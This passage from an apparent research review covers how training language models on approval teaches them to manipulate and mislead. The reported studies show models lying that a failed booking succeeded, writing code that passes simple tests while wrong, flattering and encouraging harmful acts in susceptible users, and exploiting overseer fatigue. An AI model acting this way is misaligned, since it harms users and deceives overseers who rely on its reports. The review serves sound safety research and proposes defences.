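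To test whether real reward models favor agreement with the user, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a previous answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that did not, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average.

The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the final answers more sycophantic where the rewards favoured agreement and less sycophantic where they favoured correction. Training on approval therefore doesn't always make a model more sycophantic, although the model in the study was more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before.

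A reward model may sometimes reward agreement because it can't reliably identify the right answer. Raters may also share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this makes people especially poor judges of replies to their own questions. If so, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users would teach more sycophancy than ratings from separate contractors.

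### Training on users who can be swayed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to target susceptible people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users. Each round of training went as follows:

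1. The chatbot talked with simulated users for one or two exchanges, and the users rated its replies.
2. The researchers kept the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, as if users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down.
3. A training algorithm made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the others less likely.

They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving, in four settings:

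| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a desire to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky act | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
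| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model rarely behaved badly, except in some conversations about risky acts. The algorithm could find new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing its users into two groups. Some had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged their harmful desires. The others seemed independent and preferred appropriate advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful desires while behaving properly with almost everyone else. It still did so when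 their descriptions didn't call them gullible, which suggests that any reliable difference between the groups would have been enough for the model to learn this behaviour.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said, and rarely gave an openly harmful motive. Training had rewarded only the replies, so these justifications were a by-product. What a model writes about its reasoning may not match how it produces the reply, so the justifications are poor evidence that it intended to manipulate. The ratings explain the manipulation well enough without assuming such an intention.

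### Why the safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues tested two remedies that developers might try. One was to mix examples of good behaviour from two public safety datasets into the training data. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. A likely reason is that the model could behave well on the sort of request found in the safety datasets and still encourage a susceptible user in the therapy setting.

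The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving the judge a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped more than the safety data did, but no version worked well in every setting.

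In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. For example, a reply that is slightly too sympathetic towards someone's drug use may pass the filter, and if such replies earn the best ratings, training makes the model even more sympathetic towards drug use.

In the booking setting, the judge caught the model falsely saying that a booking had succeeded, and training with the filter stopped these lies. The model then learned to discourage users from making the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The judge often missed this, and a user would probably find it harder to detect than a missing ticket. Users still disliked hearing about errors, so training rewarded the model for finding another way to avoid a bad rating.

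Standard safety tests missed much of the problem too. The trained models often scored no worse than the original model on published tests of sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference from the original model's scores. These tests use general questions without the cues that the model had learned to associate with susceptible users. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Adding safety data improved the test scores but did not fix the behaviour in the therapy setting, so a developer who relied on the tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

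A better check is to examine conversations like those used in training. The researchers used a judge model to do this, and it detected the overt harm in the therapy and political settings but was less reliable at detecting subtle steering. Outside evaluators usually can't do this check because they don't have the developer's training conversations.

### How far can simulated users be trusted?

The researchers chose the 2% share of susceptible users for the experiment and wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful encouragement. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist and the model can recognise them, but not how many there are or how clearly they reveal themselves.

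Real people are also less consistent than simulated ones. The same person may welcome encouragement one day and complain about it the next, which would weaken the signal. But a commercial chatbot that remembers past conversations may have far more clues about a user than one short background description provides. Williams and colleagues call their setting on risky acts unrealistic because its users always had a good experience if they went ahead.

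The experiment used only fairly small models. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the 27-billion-parameter version. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training on short ones. The experiment is therefore evidence that models can learn manipulation that is rewarded almost immediately, but it does not show whether a model would learn to manipulate someone gradually.

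*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a similar conflict between approval and honesty when language models were trained to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. Sales rose 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose 14.0%, and vote share rose 4.9% while disinformation rose 22.3%. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Explicit instructions to stay truthful did not prevent the deceptive marketing or disinformation from increasing. These are relative increases, so a large one may still mean that few messages contained disinformation.

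A contractor who rates a coding assistant is harder to target than the users in these therapy chats. The assistant usually has no information about who will score its work, so training can teach it to exploit only weaknesses that many raters share, such as having too little time to check everything.

### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this weakness with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew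 whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

The researchers used two reward models for the questions. A task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one was trained on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

| Before and after RLHF | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
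|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in outputs that people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The outputs barely became more correct, if at all. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than chance. This was not because they made less effort, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. The fault lay in what the researchers had rewarded, because when they rewarded a model for actual correctness instead, it became more accurate and misled people much less often.

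The programming task shows most clearly how this can happen. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how people checked programs and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. The researchers then rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests, including ones the students later wrote, even when the programs were wrong. The code also became harder to read, which made the students more dependent on their tests.

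A coding assistant could learn the same habit from a rater who runs two quick checks and approves whatever passes, even if neither acts dishonestly.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this work but found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The passages in the question task averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500 during training, so 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models received none of the passage. The model being trained often could not have found the right answer, and the reward model could not have identified it, so training could reward little except a persuasive argument.

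When Chandna and colleagues trained their own copy of the model with the general reward, it gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then restored the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed around 50% in the original experiment.

They also tried the newer model with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so by their definition the model was no longer gaming the reward. This definition is narrower than necessary for Wen and colleagues' main claim, which was that approval can rise without any improvement in accuracy. The replication did not include human judges, so it can't show whether the new model's wrong answers were more convincing.

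In the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues respond that many developers shorten long texts to save computing power. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate busy people who can't check every source. The second point has some merit, since raters often judge work they have no time to verify. But the original paper did not mention this choice, and imitating busy raters can't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer.

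The question task is therefore weak evidence about RLHF as a competent developer would practise it, and better evidence about what happens when neither the model nor its judge can determine the truth. The programming result has held up better, though it comes from only ten students and its p-value is 0.049. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues still say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

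The critics don't dispute that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people. One of them, Carroll, helped lead the study with simulated users. They distinguish contractors' ratings, which Wen and colleagues were trying to imitate, from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, where they consider the danger already proven.

### What happened when companies trained on users' reactions

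The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

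The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so its account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings-based reward.

OpenAI's checks before the release failed in much the same way as those in the simulated experiment. The results of its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. That response was measured partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the company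 had just added to training. If users approve of flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in such a trial. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good.

Meta has published a more controlled comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot on helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, varying only the weight given to hearts, and randomly assigned real users to one of the versions.

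| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase was only from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Most of the visible change was in tone, with the chatbot becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks.

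The goodbyes were a mild form of feedback gaming. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version began saying goodbye when nobody wanted to leave, sometimes in every message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

This is evidence that training on users' approval can change a chatbot's behaviour at the expense of its usefulness. The change was much milder than in the simulations. Han and colleagues did not report the chatbot encouraging drug use or singling out vulnerable people, but they weren't looking for such targeting, and a comparison of averages could easily miss it. They also kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, which limited how far the model could go to get a heart.

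### Do people approve of conversations that may harm them?

The simulated therapy users gave good ratings to replies that were bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this among real users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They focused on conversations that could disempower users, meaning distort their beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values.

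Software classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common serious problem was severe potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In most of these conversations, Claude validated something the user already believed, such as an elaborate theory of persecution. It rarely made things up. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% about software development.

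The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average, for all three problems. So did conversations with signs that the person had actually adopted a false belief. Users approved much less often than average when they had apparently acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't their own, and many of them expressed regret.

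Approval is likely to be least reliable as a warning when a model's influence has worked completely. Someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote for her can give it a thumbs down if she returns to the conversation, but someone who has come to believe a false story has no reason to complain.

The study doesn't show that approval caused Claude's behaviour. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Disempowering conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. But the mix of users and topics was changing too, and people may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

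Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude would encourage such replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering behaviour, generated 32 replies to each, and had a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness pick the best. Letting it choose from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering picks. This is more reassuring than the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it also means the reward model did little to discourage disempowering replies. The flat average may also hide increases on some prompts and decreases on others, like those Shapira and colleagues found.

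## How well do overseers withstand persuasion and fatigue?

Training a model on its overseers' approval can reward it for influencing them only if they give in. An overseer may give in because the model argues well, or because she has approved a hundred similar requests that day and has stopped reading them. Most persuasion experiments used students or members of the public, and much of the research on fatigue comes from aviation and medicine. It is therefore unclear how well the findings apply to people who check AI systems for a living.

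### How persuasive are current models?

The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) brings together dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, concludes that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. It also reports that a model in one of its tests tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code.

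Most of those participants seem to come from one project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked to chatbots about politics. The researchers tested 19 models on more than 700 issues and measured how far the conversations moved people's agreement on a 100-point scale. In a talk on the institute's research, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) put the effect of frontier models at 12 to 16 points.

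How the researchers adapted a model affected its persuasiveness more than its size or the information it had about the person. Better instructions raised persuasiveness by up to 27%, and extra training raised it by up to 51%. One form of that training resembled RLHF, since the researchers built a reward model to predict which replies would persuade people, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring of several drafts. The successful methods worked mainly by making the model include more facts, or apparent facts, in its replies.

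The same methods made the models less accurate. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), a summary from one of the universities involved, describes this as a trade-off. It can arise even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, because a model that has to supply many claims may run out of true ones. A coding assistant that also piles up claims might give twelve technical reasons for an edit when the rater has time to check two.

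*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy proposal, chatted with a model or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The table shows the human persuaders' effect, measured against a chat about something unrelated to politics, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

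| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not make them significantly more persuasive.

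Much of the AI's advantage came from writing longer replies faster. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the models sent 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to about human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters but was still as persuasive as they were. This suggests that a review screen could weaken an assistant's influence by limiting how much it can write, though the researchers changed length and speed together, so either could be responsible.

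Some writers doubt that such results carry over to ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if they did, political campaigns and intelligence agencies should already be getting visible results from AI persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, are also sceptical about real-world influence. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, found that in experiments AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing, but that documented use for manipulation was not yet widespread.

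One likely reason for the gap is attention. Researchers pay participants to read the whole conversation, but voters outside a study can stop reading at any time. An overseer is more like a participant, because her job includes reading what the model writes.

### Advice from an assistant that is always wrong

Unlike a political opinion, an edit can be shown to work or fail, so an overseer might notice that an assistant keeps making mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with psychology students. The students first answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, with false information if necessary.

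In the first four conversations, the model was always right for some students and always wrong for others. Students who received feedback learned the correct answer after each of these conversations. In the fifth, the model argued against each student's own answer. The table shows how many students then switched to the model's answer.

| Experiment | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
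|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference. Students in the second experiment partly noticed the errors, but they relied on the always-wrong model just as much as the always-right one, even though they rated it as incorrect more often (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

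Feedback protected people from a bad adviser but made them more vulnerable to a good adviser's mistakes. Among students who were confident and correct, 67% gave up their answer for the model's after seeing it be right four times, compared with 38% of those who had received no confirmation that it was right. Coding assistants are right about many things, so an overseer may be more likely to be misled by an assistant with a deservedly good record than by one that fails constantly.

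Even when students knew the model was often wrong, they could not tell why. In the first experiment, they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. An overseer who also cannot tell the two apart might report a bug when she should report an attempt to mislead her.

The model had much more influence when it conversed with students. In the third experiment, 42% switched after a conversation, but only 17% did after a hint that stated the answer without giving reasons. Explanations can therefore help overseers notice a mistake or persuade them to accept it.

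The model was sometimes more persuasive when it was right. In the first conversation, before it had a track record, students who felt sure of an answer the model disagreed with were persuaded 84% of the time when the model was right and 57% when it was wrong. In the first two experiments, this advantage disappeared on questions that students felt unsure about. People seem to need some knowledge of their own to recognise a bad argument, and an overseer may lack that knowledge when an assistant works outside her speciality.

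### Does it help to check for a living?

These students could not look anything up, and in the first experiment their conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Professional overseers may have better tools, more time and a reputation to protect. But motivation alone does not seem to be enough. Wen and colleagues' readers accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained with RLHF, even though they were paid more for correct judgements.

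Expertise helps more, but experts also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In a 2023 study by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of the readings right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got about 20% right and very experienced ones got 46% right.

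Prior knowledge made a smaller difference in the persuasion experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Both figures are relative to human persuaders, so they do not show how much the AI changed knowledgeable people's views overall.

Extra time helps only if the overseer spends it gathering evidence. She could read the coding assistant's explanation three times and still not know whether the program works, whereas running it once might settle the question. Agents can also produce claims faster than people can check them. If a developer gives the overseer twice as long but the assistant writes four times as much, she has less time for each claim.

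A second adviser can help overseers check what the first one says. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues asked human judges questions about stories they could not read in full. Judges who heard from one human expert, who argued for a wrong answer half the time, chose correctly 74% of the time. When two human experts argued for opposite answers, the figure rose to 84%. The following year, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the experts. Human judges who watched the models debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges who had no help.

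Debate does not always work. In an earlier experiment by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, two rounds of argument did not help people answer difficult reading questions. The successful experiments also gave each side access to the story, so an expert could expose a false claim by quoting the text. Someone rating a coding assistant's edit could get similar help from a second model that argues the edit is faulty and points to lines or test results she can inspect. But if both models have the same blind spot, the debate will not reveal the real fault.

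### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

An overseer who can resist a good argument may still get tired and stop reading the arguments. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" by eroding the abilities needed to supervise agents.

A user of a current AI agent has to pursue her own goal while judging whether the agent's plans, tool calls and permission requests are safe. The agent produces this material faster than she can absorb it, and most of its requests are routine. She may develop approval fatigue, meaning that her attention declines as the agent repeatedly asks her to approve its actions.

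In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. Operators who hand routine work to a machine lose practice at it, but must still take over when the machine fails, which is when the work is hardest. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents. If the coding assistant writes all the code, its overseer gets less practice at programming and may eventually be unable to recognise a subtle bug. People who start their careers with such tools may never acquire the skill.

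This position paper gathers other people's evidence and reports no new experiment. The evidence that people over-rely on automated advice is strong and covers several professions, but the evidence that using AI causes a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain activity during writing doesn't measure how well someone can check an agent's work.

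In a more relevant study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that experienced doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the decline. The doctors were also using AI to help them search, which is different from supervising an agent.

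### Can tired approvals corrupt training?

The part of the argument that matters most for training is also the most conjectural. Mitchell and colleagues describe a "potential" feedback loop in which tired people approve work too easily, developers train on those approvals, and the model learns to produce smooth summaries and simple plans that get even less scrutiny. Each link is plausible, but the paper does not show the complete loop in any deployed system.

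Careless approval alone does not create such a loop. Suppose an alert reviewer approves 90% of the coding assistant's sound edits and 30% of its faulty ones, while a tired reviewer approves 95% of both. The tired reviewer's decisions contain no information about quality, so mixing them into the training data weakens the training signal, but sound edits are still approved more often overall.

The loop requires tired people to favour something other than quality. Suppose a tired reviewer approves 95% of faulty edits that come with short, confident summaries, but only 80% of sound edits that come with long, careful ones. The alert reviewer still approves 30% and 90% of them. If t is the share of reviews that come from tired people, the approval rates are

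sound edits with careful summaries = 90 − 10t
faulty edits with confident summaries = 30 + 65t

The two are equal when t = 0.8, so training would favour the faulty edits only if tired people did more than 80% of the reviewing. Below that share, it would still favour the sound edits, though less strongly than it should. The threshold could be much lower with different approval rates, so a developer would need to measure those rates.

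Mitchell and colleagues propose a way to check for the loop in practice. A developer would record signs of fatigue, such as falling review times, and see whether the assistant's style changes with them. If its summaries became shorter and more confident as reviewers tired, that would support the conjecture. Approval fatigue begins as a side effect of use, but in this case training would have taught the assistant to exploit it without any designer choosing that outcome.

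### How often do people approve what agents ask?

Anthropic's 2026 article *Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of the coding agent's requests for permission. Approval fatigue could explain this figure, but so could careful review. If 7% of the requests were bad and users refused exactly those, the approval rate would also be 93%. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know which requests deserved refusal, or at least how long users spent on each.

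*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, another Anthropic study from 2026, found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

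That counts against the simplest version of the thesis, that people become steadily more passive the longer they use an agent. It doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors. They may have given the agent harder tasks that needed more correction, and people who struggled to supervise it may have stopped using it before becoming experienced.

Research on medical alerts suggests that fatigue depends on what people have to review. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became less likely to accept software reminders as they received more of them, especially repeated reminders for the same patient. The researchers found no evidence that clinicians became less responsive to a new alert merely because time had passed. Fatigue led these clinicians to reject reminders, whereas it supposedly leads people using coding agents to approve requests, but in both cases the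 easiest response is the one that lets people get on with their work.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point explains why supervision is difficult but doesn't show that people can't learn it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students who got quick feedback learned to distrust a bad adviser within four conversations. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study also caught more hidden defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had turned out, though practice may have helped too. The argument that oversight will permanently decline is strongest where overseers never find out whether they were right.

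### Friction, rest and practice

The first remedy Mitchell and colleagues propose is friction, which makes the overseer think before she can approve. She might have to record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before a risky step. Before opening the edit, the coding assistant's rater could write down which files she expects it to change, so that an unexpected file would stand out.

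A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues supports this approach. People relied less on wrong AI suggestions when the interface made them think first than when it only added explanations. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose its review screen by user satisfaction could remove the features that made its reviewers more careful. The benefits were greater for people who scored high on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Jones and colleagues found that such people also resisted persuasion best.

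Adding friction to every action would make fatigue worse. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest setting clear limits on what an agent can do alone, checking routine properties automatically and grouping related actions for review. Instead of approving 40 small edits one at a time, an overseer could read a complete list of changes after each logical unit of work. She would still have to approve irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, before they happened.

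Organisations can also enforce breaks, divide long tasks into shifts and rotate people between work with and without AI. Regular unaided practice should help overseers keep the skill they need to judge an agent, just as pilots practise flying by hand. Even a well-rested overseer has a reason to stop looking for faults if her employer pays her for the number of edits she approves.

A company can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors in the work they review. This gives reviewers the prompt feedback that Jones and colleagues' students needed. It also makes errors less rare, which helps because people tend to miss a larger share of rare targets. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

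Planted errors resemble the deliberate mistakes made by Knox and colleagues' Tetris agent, which learned less well than an ordinary one. A company can avoid part of this problem by keeping planted errors and their ratings out of the training data. It also has to keep any planted bugs that the reviewer misses out of the real program. Reviewers may also become good at finding planted bugs without getting better at finding the assistant's real ones.

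Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy whatever the company measures. If a company treats quick decisions as a sign of fatigue, a tired reviewer can wait before pressing the button. Research on other kinds of automation supports much of their list, but nobody has shown that the full list keeps agent overseers effective over months of work.

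### Exposing manipulation as it happens

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct defence against persuasion, an interface that points out an AI system's manipulative tactics during the conversation. They recruited 488 people to ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

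After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface labelled replies that applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. These participants could open a reply to see the relevant phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. The other 250 talked to the same chatbot without the notice, labels or explanations.

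Participants rated how true a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective, while those with it moved 3.3 points. Their trust in the chatbot's intentions was also lower, averaging 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. However, they continued the conversation with no sign of resistance in 40.5% of their messages, and confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than 5%.

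The comparison doesn't show which part of the interface helped. A warning that the chatbot could be manipulative might have produced much of the effect even without an explanation of its tactics. Every participant also had a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment could not measure how often such labels would turn people against good advice. This matters because an overseer who distrusts every confident explanation will reject sound work as well as faulty work.

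A larger obstacle is that the interface did not have to detect the manipulation, because it took its labels from the tactic and incentive the chatbot had planned before writing each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately with each other (κ between 0.35 and 0.49), and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs (κ between 0.01 and 0.11).

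The interface therefore suits cases where someone has given a system a manipulative objective and the warning software can read its plans. A coding assistant that has learned from ratings to sound too certain may have no such plan. Automatic checks of its reports against the record of its work, like those Yang and colleagues tested, would help its overseer more because they don't depend on recognising manipulation.

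## When is influence on an overseer legitimate?

Two members of Smith and colleagues' team often disagreed when labelling manipulative tactics in chat transcripts, perhaps partly because manipulation has no agreed definition. People usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which gives someone reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. But a doctor's reassuring manner is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and few patients would call it manipulative.

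Overseers also differ from the shoppers and voters in most discussions of manipulation. If the coding assistant flatters its rater into approving a faulty edit, she may enjoy the flattery, but the harm falls mainly on people who later use a model trained on her approval.

### Five accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) reviews the main definitions of manipulation. One holds that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal message that made someone buy a drink without considering it, if such messages worked as well as people imagine. But this definition leaves out guilt trips, because the target still uses her reason when she weighs the guilt and decides. A looser version, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, is too broad because it would include dressing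 up for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treated manipulation as a kind of trickery. On his account, a belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous without cause. The account applies well to influence on overseers because it covers misdirected attention as well as lies. A summary that dwells on the one file that went smoothly could trick a rater even if every sentence is true.

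Nagging is the usual counterexample, because a teenager who asks for a phone twenty times a day isn't deceiving anyone. In 2025 Noggle replied that nagging also works by inducing a mistake, because the parent gives in against her better judgement. That doesn't fit every case, since some parents may reasonably decide that buying the phone is worth it to stop the nagging.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. They think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level may be manipulating its customers, but that a nutrition label isn't manipulative. They also allow that a manipulative nudge can be justified. Their account explains why people who discover the influence feel "played".

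Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is obvious. His example is a marketing expert who sees more and more ads for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows exactly why they appear, but she starts to doubt her decision not to have children. Susser and colleagues suspect that overt guilt trips and temptations are usually failed attempts at covert ones. Klenk replies that this makes manipulation depend on whether the target notices, so the same act would stop being manipulation if the target happened to discover it. Their view could also shift blame onto a victim who failed to notice. Smith and colleagues defined manipulation as covert steering, yet people whose screens showed the chatbot's tactics still moved slightly towards its objective, and on a strict reading of that definition, the remaining influence was no longer manipulation.

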